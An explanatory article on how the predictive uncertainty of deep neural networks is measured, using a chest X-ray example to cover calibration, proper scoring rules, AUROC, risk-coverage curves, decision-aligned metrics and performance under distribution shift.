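# Can the predictive uncertainty of deep networks be evaluated, and why is it hard to test in deployment?

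## What is predictive uncertainty, and what would make it good?

Predictive uncertainty is a machine-learning model's indication of how likely its prediction is to be wrong, given either as a probability distribution over the possible answers or as a single score. Most of the interest in it concerns deep neural networks, which are functions with many layers and a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Deep networks read medical scans, interpret satellite pictures and guide robots, and all of them are sometimes wrong. A radiologist who knew which outputs to distrust could read those scans personally and leave the rest to the network. But a network that gives 95% probability to the wrong class provides false assurance (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy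 deep learning*), and the error may go unquestioned.

The confidence a network assigns to its answers can be useless even when the network is accurate, and very useful even when its accuracy is mediocre.

### From an X-ray to a number

Imagine a network that sorts chest X-rays into three classes: normal, pneumonia and collapsed lung. A film goes in as a grid of pixel brightnesses, passes through the layers, and comes out as three raw numbers, the logits, one per class. Suppose they are 2 for pneumonia, 1 for normal and −1 for collapsed lung. A function with the name softmax turns these logits $z_k$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

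$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For this film, the result is 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The network predicts pneumonia. Its confidence, the probability it gives to the predicted class, is about 71%.

An uncertainty score is a single number for each input that is meant to be higher when the prediction deserves less trust. The simplest is one minus the confidence, here 0.295. Another common choice is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which uses all three probabilities. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely, at about 1.58 bits for three classes. For this film, the entropy is 1.03 bits.

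Nothing in the procedure ensures that the 71% is accurate. Softmax turns any three numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, so they look like probabilities, and training mostly raises the probability of the labelled class. Researchers have therefore devised ways to get better estimates, three of which are very common.

- **Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. The developer picks the constant that best fits some labelled examples kept out of training. With a constant of 2, the confidence above drops from 71% to 55%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too.
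- **Monte Carlo dropout** builds on dropout, a training trick that switches off a random fraction of the network's internal units at each step. The Monte Carlo version keeps switching units off after training. The same film goes through many times, each time with different units missing. The average gives the class probabilities, and the spread between passes gives a further uncertainty score.
- **A deep ensemble** is several networks, commonly five, that the developer trains separately from different random starting weights. Their averaged output is the prediction. It costs about five times as much as one network, and on Gillis and Trappenberg's reading of the benchmarks it is still the standard that cheaper methods have to match.

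All of these produce a set of probabilities and a score, so the same tests can apply to any of them.

### Two reasons for a 50/50

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which more training data would not remove. For example, if half of all patients with the same faint shadow on otherwise identical X-rays have pneumonia, training on another million X-rays would not change that proportion. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. A model trained only on adults' X-rays would have this kind of uncertainty about a small child's X-ray, and adding a few thousand children's X-rays to the training set would reduce it considerably.

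A single output of 50/50 does not reveal whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021, *Prior and Posterior Networks*). An ensemble can do somewhat better. Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia. On one X-ray, all four answer 50%. On another, two answer 95% and two answer 5%. The average is 50% both times, with an entropy of one bit. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first X-ray and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the second. Researchers usually interpret the remainder as epistemic uncertainty and the subtracted part as aleatoric.

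Disagreement is only a sign of missing knowledge, though, and it can be absent even when knowledge is missing. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that if every member of the ensemble gives high probability to the same wrong class, the spread is small and the score is low.

Ulmer and colleagues compared three methods on petal measurements from three species of iris. They fitted an ensemble of 50 networks, a network with Monte Carlo dropout, and a prior network, which outputs a distribution over possible probability vectors rather than a single one. They then tested each method on a point far from every flower in the data. The ensemble and the dropout network still put more probability on two of the three species, though with more uncertainty than elsewhere. The prior network's output was close to uniform. This is weak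 evidence for preferring prior networks, because the demonstration used only three test points and comes from a survey devoted to prior networks and related methods. But it shows that reasonable methods, given the same data, can produce quite different uncertainty for the same flower.

The line between the two types also depends on the modeller. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention" and note that the same variability can count as either type, depending on the model and its inputs. If the hospital adds a side view of the chest, some of the shadows whose ambiguity was put down to chance may become easy to interpret, because the side view supplies information that the frontal film left out.

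### When the inputs change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it is later used on. Our X-ray reader could encounter several kinds.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. For example, a hospital might start sending more films from a portable machine. These films are blurrier, but the probability of pneumonia given any particular film stays the same. In label shift, the class frequencies change but the appearance of each class does not, as when an epidemic raises pneumonia from 5% of patients to 20% but pneumonia looks the same on film. In semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the classes the model knows, such as a film showing a tumour or a misfiled film of a knee.

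Label shift is easy to underrate because no single image looks odd, but it changes the correct probabilities. If the correct probability of pneumonia for an X-ray was 50% when 5% of patients had it, it is about 83% when 20% do.

Not everyone uses these names in the same way. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate "label shift" with a cough that points to a different illness once a pandemic has begun. In that example, the probability of the label given the input changes, and the appearance of each illness may change too.

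An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. An OOD detector flags an input as OOD when its score passes a threshold. The term OOD covers many kinds of input. Gawlikowski and colleagues contrast a blurred photograph of a dog with a photograph of a bird, both given to a network trained only on cats and dogs. The network has a correct label for the blurred dog but none for the bird.

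Gawlikowski and colleagues think the network is very unlikely to split its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog" when shown the bird. The bird's features fit "cat" badly, but they may fit "dog" even worse, and most of the probability then goes to "cat". Softmax only compares the classes with one another, so its output cannot show that all of them fit poorly.

### Three jobs for one number

People ask for different things when they ask for good uncertainty, and a network can deliver one of them without the rest.

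One property of good predictive uncertainty is calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. A doctor who must weigh a drug's side effects against the chance of pneumonia needs the predicted chance to match how often pneumonia occurs among patients given the same prediction.

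Good uncertainty scores can also rank the likely errors as the most uncertain predictions. If the hospital can give only one film in ten a second reading, it wants that tenth to contain as many of the network's mistakes as possible. Selective prediction lets a model abstain on the inputs it is least certain about, and it requires only the order of the scores.

People also want an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, so that the knee goes to a human being and not into the pneumonia statistics.

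The usual measure for a ranking is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a handful of cases one can find it by counting. Suppose the network reads five films and gets three right and two wrong. The uncertainty scores of the right ones are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and those of the wrong ones are 0.20 and 0.40. Pair each wrong film with each right film, which makes six pairs. The wrong film at 0.40 outscores all three right ones. The wrong film at 0.20 outscores two of them and loses to the one at 0.30. That is five pairs out of six in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie counts as half.)

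In general, AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random case that should be flagged above a random case that should not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83, even though the confidences would then run from 96% to 99.5% on films where the network was right three times in five. The alarm's AUROC is calculated the same way, with unfamiliar films in place of films the network got wrong.

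Three hypothetical networks read the same ten chest X-rays and get the same eight right. Each then receives five knee X-rays.

| Network | Confidence on the 8 right films | On the 2 wrong films | On the 5 knees | Average confidence on chests (accuracy is 80%) | AUROC for errors | AUROC for knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 98.6% | 1 | 0.4 |
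| C | 99% | 99% | 60% | 99% | 0.5 | 1 |

Network A is perfectly calibrated on chest films, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which film to check. It gives every chest film the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, which Valdenegro-Toro lists among the ways to "cheat" calibration. Network B's confidence perfectly separates its errors from its correct answers, yet an answer it gives with 97% confidence is wrong, and it is slightly worse than chance at telling knee films from chest films. Network C detects every knee film, but its confidence on chest films carries no information.

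Real networks are rarely this lopsided, but in practice, too, the jobs can require different uncertainty for the same input. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small pictures of clothing. Entropy separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.97, which is high, though the data sets are simple and the two kinds of picture look nothing alike. Even so, some of the clothing received very low entropy, and some malformed digits received high entropy. High entropy on a barely legible 7 is desirable if the score is meant to warn of likely errors, but it is a false positive if the score is meant to detect only clothing.

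### The missing column

We can grade the network's prediction of pneumonia by comparing it with the diagnosis recorded for the X-ray, but the data set has no correct uncertainty to compare with the network's 71%. The diagnosis for a single X-ray can't show whether 71% was right either, because a patient having pneumonia is just as compatible with 55% or 99%.

In their survey of the field, Gawlikowski and colleagues write that a ground-truth uncertainty is "in general not available", and they count this among the reasons safety-critical applications have been slow to adopt uncertainty estimation methods. They also see problems with constructing a ground truth. If the true uncertainty is defined as the disagreement among human readers, it is unclear how many readers are needed and who should choose them. They also object that existing measures, including calibration error, describe a whole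 test set, while a doctor has to decide about one patient.

Five years later, Valdenegro-Toro's notes explain that aleatoric uncertainty can be labeled with extra work. Several people annotate each image, or an instrument repeats each measurement, and the spread of the results becomes the target. Epistemic uncertainty has no such labels because it is "completely defined by the model and not by data itself". Retraining the network on the same films from different random weights will change its epistemic uncertainty even though nothing about the patients has changed, so no annotator could have written down the right value in advance.

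Evaluators therefore use information that a test set does contain. To test calibration, they compare confidence with the labels over a large group of predictions. To test ranking, they need a record of which predictions were right, and to test the alarm, they need a record of which data set each image came from. For tomorrow's patients, none of this information is available when the doctor must decide whether to rely on the output.

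## What can labelled test data show about a network's uncertainty?

Suppose the hospital has kept several thousand chest films out of training. They come from the same machines and the same sort of patients as the training films, and each has a trusted diagnosis. Evaluation is rarely easier than this, because every confidence can be compared with a known outcome and the results should carry over to further films of the same kind. The labels still leave some questions open, and which of two networks has the better uncertainty estimates can depend on which standard measure is used.

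### Log loss and the Brier score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a prediction and the correct class into a penalty. Two of them dominate. If $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class, then

$$\text{log loss} = -\ln p_y \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$$

where $o_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Evaluators average the penalty over the test set, and lower is better.

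The network gave the film from the previous section a probability of 0.705 for pneumonia, 0.260 for normal and 0.035 for collapsed lung. If the patient has pneumonia, the log loss is 0.35 and the Brier score is 0.16. If the lung has collapsed, the log loss is 3.35 and the Brier score is 1.50. The Brier score can't exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit. If a network gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, its log loss for that film is 13.8.

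Both are proper scoring rules, which means that their expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The two-class case shows why. Say that a fraction $q$ of films like this one show pneumonia, and the network outputs $p$. With the penalty $(p - o)^2$, the average penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't contain $p$, and the squared term is zero only at $p = q$, so the average penalty is lowest there. For log loss, the slope of the average penalty is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the minimum is again at $q$. Under either score, overstating or understating the probability increases the average penalty.

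*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes the general form of this split. The expected loss under any proper scoring rule is the sum of an entropy and a divergence. The entropy is the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which states the true probabilities, and it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The divergence is the network's regret, meaning how much its expected loss exceeds that predictor's.

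Proper scores are therefore good for comparing networks. The entropy is the same for two networks that read the same films, so the difference between their average scores estimates the difference between their regrets. But nobody knows the entropy of chest films, so we can't tell from a score of 0.16 how much a better network could lower that score.

### Calibration error

A hospital may want a more specific answer, namely whether 80% means 80%. To estimate the expected calibration error (ECE), evaluators sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size:

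$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_j - \text{confidence}_j\right|$$

$n_j$ is the number of predictions in group $j$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. As an example, suppose two models make predictions on the same 100 cases, and each confidence is scored against 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8 on all 100 | 0.95 on 60 cases, 0.575 on 40 |
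| Right answers | 80 | 57 of the 60 and 23 of the 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.16 | 0.126 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated and 80% accurate. Model B is plainly more useful, because it picks out 40 cases that need a second look, and both proper scores register the difference. A second way of splitting the squared error shows where it comes from. If every prediction in group $j$ has the same confidence $c_j$, the group's accuracy is $a_j$, its share of the cases is $w_j$, and the overall accuracy is $a$, then

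$$\text{mean squared error} = \sum_j w_j(c_j - a_j)^2 \;-\; \sum_j w_j(a_j - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration and is zero for both models. The second measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and is zero for A and 0.034 for B. The last term is 0.16 for both. ECE has a counterpart to the first sum but not the second, so separating easy cases from hard ones does not improve a model's ECE.

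That alone would only give A and B equal ECE, but A can score better. Suppose B's confidences are the exact true probabilities, and we draw a fresh hundred cases, 60 easy and 40 hard. By chance, the accuracy in each group will land a little above or below its true value, and B's ECE will average about 0.038. Model A puts all the cases into one group, where chance deviations on the easy and hard cases can offset each other, and its ECE will average about 0.028. The true probabilities get the worse expected score, so ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

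The example also shows that ECE estimates are biased upward. Neither model has any calibration error in the long run, but both have a positive ECE on almost any finite sample because absolute gaps never cancel between groups. For a perfectly calibrated model, a group of $n$ predictions at 80% confidence has an average gap of about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.10 for ten predictions, 0.03 for a hundred and 0.01 for a thousand. An ECE of 0.03 on a small test set may therefore be due to chance alone. To check, an evaluator can repeatedly simulate right and wrong answers using the network's own confidences, recompute the ECE each time, and see whether the real ECE is unusually large compared with the simulated ones.

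The choice of groups can push the estimate the other way. Suppose a group covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of its predictions have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, and half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 81% of the time. Every stated probability is off by 0.08, but the group's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero. Narrower groups would expose the error, but each would hold fewer predictions, so chance would again inflate the estimate. Splitting a group never lowers the ECE on a given test set, because gaps that used to cancel now count separately. With one prediction per group, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences around 80% would get an ECE of about 0.32. So an ECE means little without the number of groups and the size of the test set, and two published values are comparable only if both match.

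### A thousand images at 70%

Suppose a network gives 70% confidence to its prediction for each of 1,000 images and gets 700 right. Its calibration on these images is perfect. Each prediction may really have had a 70% chance of being right, in which case no one could have done better with the same pictures. Or 700 may have been certain to be right and 300 certain to be wrong, and a person with the right knowledge could have said in advance which were which.

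The test data fit both explanations equally well, since the mean squared error is 0.21 and the log loss 0.61 in either case. The labels let us measure only the total error, not how much of it is entropy and how much is regret. The squared error of 0.21 is all entropy if each outcome had a 70% chance, and all regret if the outcomes were certain.

A million images at 70% confidence with 700,000 correct would be just as ambiguous as 1,000 with 700 correct, because each image still has only one outcome, though labels from several people can sometimes stand in for more. Evaluators can look for smaller groups in which accuracy differs from 70%. If 250 of the 300 errors are on films from portable machines, 70% was the wrong number for those films and for the others too. If evaluators find no such group, there may still be one they didn't think to check. A test set can therefore show calibration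 only over the groups that someone checked, and each patient belongs to many groups.

### Ranking the errors

The AUROC for errors is the usual measure of how well a model's confidence ranks likely errors first. Model A scores 0.5 because it gives every prediction the same confidence. Model B scores 0.78.

Since no data set records the correct uncertainty, it is fair to ask whether this number has any connection to it. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, prove that it does. They take as ground truth the true probability of misclassification, that is, the chance that the network's answer for a given input is wrong. For two-class problems and an unlimited test set, they show that an uncertainty score reaches the highest possible AUROC if and only if it ranks inputs in the same order as this probability. (A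 disagreement on a set of inputs with total probability zero doesn't matter.)

Suppose the network has a 40% chance of being wrong on one film and a 10% chance on another. AUROC counts only pairs with one wrong and one right answer. The network is wrong on only the riskier film with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and on only the safer film with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Ranking the riskier film as more uncertain is therefore correct six times as often as the reverse. For every pair of films with different risks, ranking the riskier one as more uncertain is correct more often, so the best overall ranking is by risk. The evaluator can score a ranking by checking which answers were right or wrong, without knowing the risks themselves.

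The theorem identifies the best scores, but an evaluator can't use it to work out how close a given score comes to them. If B's confidences are the true probabilities, 0.78 is the highest AUROC possible on those cases, so the gap between 0.78 and 1 isn't a fault in B. In the extreme case of the 1,000 images, a network that gives them all 70% has an AUROC of 0.5. That is the maximum if the true probability was 70% for every image, but if the outcomes were certain, the maximum is 1 and the network has failed to distinguish any of the cases.

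The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the better of two imperfect scores has the higher AUROC, but Pignet and colleagues have some evidence that it usually does. They generated data from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points, so that they knew the true risks, and trained many models with different uncertainty methods and settings. The correlation between a score's AUROC and its agreement with the true risk ranking was 0.95. On three real data sets, with human annotations as a proxy for the true probabilities, it ranged from 0.65 to above 0.99. For ECE, the correlation with agreement on the risk ranking was practically zero on the artificial data. They also varied the constant in temperature scaling, which changed the ECE considerably but did not change the AUROC.

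They propose a second measure, the UQ-C-index, to address cases where a network is right by luck. For example, a network can answer "pneumonia" on a film where only 40% of such patients have it, and happen to be right. The AUROC for errors counts that as a success. The UQ-C-index replaces right and wrong with one minus the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. The scores that maximise it rank inputs by how little probability the network gives to the class that is truly most likely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the UQ-C-index was almost uncorrelated with agreement on the risk of error, so the two are not interchangeable.

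All of this applies only to in-distribution data, and Pignet and colleagues explicitly exclude out-of-distribution inputs. The proof shows that this exclusion matters, because AUROC averages over pairs of inputs drawn from the test distribution. If knees never occur in that distribution, a score can give every knee an uncertainty of zero and still count as perfect under the theorem. Rare patients present nearly the same problem, since they appear in so few pairs that a bad ranking among them hardly changes the average.

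### Risk and coverage

AUROC also doesn't measure how often the network is wrong. In the five-film example from the previous section, the errors were the third and fifth most confident predictions, and the AUROC was 0.83. Suppose a worse network gives the same scores but also gets the fourth most confident prediction wrong. Its accuracy is 40% instead of 60%, but its AUROC is 1, because its three errors are the three most uncertain predictions.

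The risk-coverage curve takes both into account. The evaluator picks a threshold and lets the network answer only where its uncertainty is low enough. Coverage is the share of films it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Moving the threshold traces out the curve. For the original five films it looks like this:

| Films answered | Coverage | Wrong answers among them | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all five films |
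|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% | 40% |

An evaluation can also score predictions with a graded loss instead of marking them right or wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends this flexibility because accuracy is often a poor guide when some classes are much rarer than others.

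To compare methods without committing to one threshold, researchers usually average the selective risk over all coverages. This is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, and for the five films it is about 0.20. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that it is the wrong thing to average. Selective risk is the right number to give a patient whose film the network has just answered. But someone judging the whole system wants to know how many of all the incoming films will end in an unnoticed error, which is the last column of the table. They call this the generalized risk, and the area under its curve the AUGRC. It is the rate of unnoticed errors, averaged over thresholds. With $a$ for accuracy,

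$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

It lies between 0 and 0.5, and lower is better. It improves whenever a useful ranking gets better, or accuracy rises while ranking quality stays fixed. It is 0.12 for the five films and 0.18 for the worse network with the perfect AUROC.

The two areas differ in how they treat confident mistakes. Sort the predictions from most to least confident. Moving an error from position 1 to position 2 improves the AURC 50 times as much as moving it from position 50 to 51, because at low coverage a single error is a large share of very few answers. In the AUGRC every step counts the same. Ten predictions with two errors are enough to show the effect:

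| Positions of the two errors (1 = most confident) | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The score with errors at 4 and 5 ranks errors worse than chance, yet its AURC is better than that of the score with errors at 1 and 10. The ordinary AURC also differs between the first two rows of the table, although accuracy and AUROC are the same. Pignet and colleagues' claim that, for a fixed network, the area under this kind of curve carries the same information as AUROC therefore doesn't hold for the ordinary AURC. Their formula for the area is exactly twice the AUGRC.

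Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. A method that learns when to abstain had better accuracy and a better ranking than entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout had the better AURC. Four very confident errors among the first method's 446 accounted for much of its worse AURC. The images that produced such confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC partly measured labelling mistakes. In a benchmark of 13 uncertainty scores on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the data sets. Resampling the test data 500 times gave stable rankings under each measure, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. No method consistently beat plain softmax confidence across all the experiments.

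Whether the extra weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the use. A clinic that plans to automate the reading of only the tenth of its films on which the network is most confident should care a great deal about an error at position 1. But the selective risk at 10% coverage would be more useful to it than an average over thresholds it will never use.

### What a mistake costs

None of these measures accounts for how the uncertainty will be used. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics needs a probability that is accurate near the point where the decision changes, and that point depends on how harmful each mistake is. If we scale the harms so that a needless treatment counts as $c$ and a missed pneumonia as $1-c$, treating is better whenever the probability of pneumonia is above $c$. When a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless prescription, $c$ is 0.1, and reporting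 90% when the probability is 60% doesn't change the treatment.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a test for the metrics themselves. Take a family of decisions, such as treat-or-not at every possible $c$. A metric $M$ is decision-aligned with the family if there are fixed weights $\pi(c)$ such that, for any set of labels,

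$$h(M(f)) = \int -U_c(f)\,\pi(c)\,dc \quad \text{for all predictions } f$$

Here $U_c(f)$ is the average payoff, always zero or negative, of acting on the predictions $f$ when the threshold is $c$, and $h$ is a strictly increasing function. The metric must rank networks exactly as their weighted average payoff does, including ties. The weights are an assumption about which losses users are likely to face.

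For the Brier score the weights are easy to find. In the two-class form $(p-o)^2$, take a patient who has pneumonia and to whom the network gives probability $p$. The doctors who fail to treat are those with a threshold above $p$, and each loses $1-c$. Give every threshold a weight of 2 and add up the losses:

$$\int_p^1 2(1-c)\,dc = (1-p)^2$$

This is the Brier penalty. With weights of $1/(c(1-c))$, the same sum equals $-\ln p$, the log loss. Schneider and colleagues take these weights from earlier work and ask whether they make sense.

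| Metric | Weight on threshold $c$ | Implied assumption about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $1/(c(1-c))$ | Extreme cost ratios matter most, without limit |
| Brier score | 2 everywhere | Every threshold matters equally |
| Accuracy | All of it at 0.5 | Both kinds of mistake cost the same |

They call the assumptions behind log loss, accuracy and the Brier score pathological. The case is strongest against log loss, which gives a threshold of 0.001 about 250 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. A doctor with a threshold of 0.001 would treat practically everyone, so a network's predictions would be of little use. Accuracy gives a missed pneumonia the same weight as an unnecessary prescription, which few doctors would accept. "Pathological" seems too strong for the Brier score, because weighting all thresholds equally is reasonable when the evaluator doesn't know who will use the network.

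ECE fails the test whatever the weights, because the effect of changing one prediction depends on the other predictions in its group. For example, if three of the four films in a confidence group show pneumonia, the observed frequency is 0.75. Suppose the network changes its probability for one film from 0.72 to 0.78. If the other three are at 0.76, the group's average moves from 0.75 to 0.765 and the ECE gets worse. If they are at 0.74, the average moves from 0.735 to 0.75 and the ECE gets better. But the cost of treating or not treating this patient doesn't depend on the other patients' probabilities. Total cost is a sum over patients, so no weighting of total costs can reproduce the ECE. The AUROC for errors and the area under the retention curve, a relative of the risk-coverage curve, fail for the same reason.

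This is consistent with the work of Pignet and colleagues, who prove which scores are best for ranking errors. Schneider and colleagues instead ask whether a metric orders all networks by the losses resulting from certain decisions. Those decisions don't include the hospital's choice of one film in ten for a second reading. A ranking measure suits that choice because whether a film is selected depends on how it compares with the others.

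Schneider and colleagues then tested how much the theory matters in practice by training ten kinds of two-class model, from logistic regression to deep ensembles, on five data sets of tabular records such as heart disease and bank marketing. They ranked the models by each metric and by the payoff from actual decisions, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Their own metrics use explicit weights, which peak at $c = 0.1$ for treat-or-not decisions. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five data sets' median values.

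| Metric | Agreement with treat-or-not decisions | Agreement when choosing a few top cases |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.50 to 0.69 | −0.24 to 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.45 to 0.72 | −0.24 to 0.63 |
| ECE | 0.16 to 0.61 | −0.29 to 0.43 |
| AUROC for errors | −0.38 to 0.76 | 0.00 to 0.69 |
| New metric for that decision | 0.58 to 0.80 | −0.11 to 1.00 |

The new metrics had an advantage here, because the costs in the test decisions came from the same weights that the metrics use. They still performed fairly well when Schneider and colleagues moved the peak for treat-or-not decisions as far as 0.9. A harder test used a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and can decline to bid when its forecast is too uncertain. Over December 2024, log loss had a τ of −0.16 with the profits, and ECE had −0.24. The new metrics reached 0.16, which is better but still a weak guide to profit, and their ranges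 over resampled days extend well below zero. In two lending studies, the new metric built for the most similar type of decision ranked first in one and second in the other.

There is a decent case for keeping the usual metrics. Log loss and the Brier score tracked the quality of treat-or-not decisions reasonably well on all five data sets, and the Brier score did about as well as the new metric in a further test with more than two classes. Neither requires a choice of weights, whereas Schneider and colleagues admit that someone could choose weights to favour a particular model. Calibration also matters to the doctor, since treating everyone above 10% makes sense only if a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 10%. ECE is a reasonable check of calibration, as long as nobody uses it to choose the best model. Schneider and colleagues themselves want researchers to keep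 reporting the standard metrics, alongside results for at least two kinds of decision with the weights stated. Similarly, Hofman and colleagues find that for selective prediction, the uncertainty score should ideally come from the same loss that the task uses.

A hospital that knows how heavily to weigh a missed pneumonia against a needless prescription can compare the networks directly. It can apply its threshold to each network's predictions on the labelled films, count both kinds of error, and add them up using those weights.

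## Does uncertainty that is reliable on test data stay reliable when the data shift?

Suppose the hospital lends its network to another hospital with older machines, and the network's accuracy falls from 85% to 60%. The harm would be limited if its confidence fell too, because the doctors there would know to rely on it less. To check whether its confidence has fallen in line with its accuracy, we need labelled data from after the shift, which are usually scarce.

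### Damaging pictures on purpose

Researchers get around the shortage by altering data that already have labels. If they blur a photograph of a dog, the correct label is still "dog", so they can compute accuracy, ECE and the Brier score exactly as before. They can also increase the blur in steps and watch how each measure changes. The trick works only while the alteration leaves the label true. (A 6 turned upside down is a 9.)

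Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used this trick in a large comparison that later studies still take as their starting point. They tested a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. They also tried cheaper versions of dropout and SVI that affect only the network's last layer. The data came from several fields:

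- **Digits.** They rotated the MNIST digits or slid them sideways by increasing amounts.
- **Photographs.** They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. Sixteen kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each gave 80 altered versions of each test set.
- **Text.** They trained networks on posts from ten newsgroups and tested them on posts from ten others.
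- **Advertising.** They used 37 million records of online advertisements, with the task of predicting clicks, and replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over all the altered versions of each data set.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ads: median | Ads: upper quartile |
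|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
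| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean test data, but calibration worsened as the corruption increased. A made-up example shows why. A two-class network has 95% confidence on every clean film and is right on 85% of them. Dividing the logits by 1.7 lowers its confidence to 85%, which matches its accuracy. On blurred films, the network's raw confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 55%. Dividing by the same constant lowers its confidence to 78%, which is still 23 points too high. The developer chose the constant using clean films, which couldn't show how far accuracy would fall on blurred ones.

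Snoek and Nado (2020), in a short summary of the study *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* published under the same title, write that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". The tables support this for the advertising data, where the scaled network had a worse ECE and Brier score than the plain one. On both sets of photographs, however, scaling improved the median and both quartiles of each measure, though not enough to make the uncertainty reliable.

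Deep ensembles performed best overall under shift. On the photographs they had the highest accuracy and the best Brier scores, and their advantage in ECE was largest on the most damaged versions. To test whether the ensembles did better only because ten networks have more capacity than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. The wider networks did no better under medium or heavy shift. Performance kept improving as ensembles grew to 50 networks, but five networks were enough for most of the gain.

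Ensembles did not do best on every dataset and metric. On the advertising data, the ensemble's ECE was no better than the plain network's, although its median Brier score was the best of any method. On ImageNet, dropout had a much better ECE than the plain network but a slightly worse Brier score. On the rotated digits, SVI clearly did best under heavy shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on clean digits. But SVI was hard to train on larger problems and did very badly on the advertising data, so results on the digits were a poor guide to results on the other datasets.

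### Pictures with no right answer

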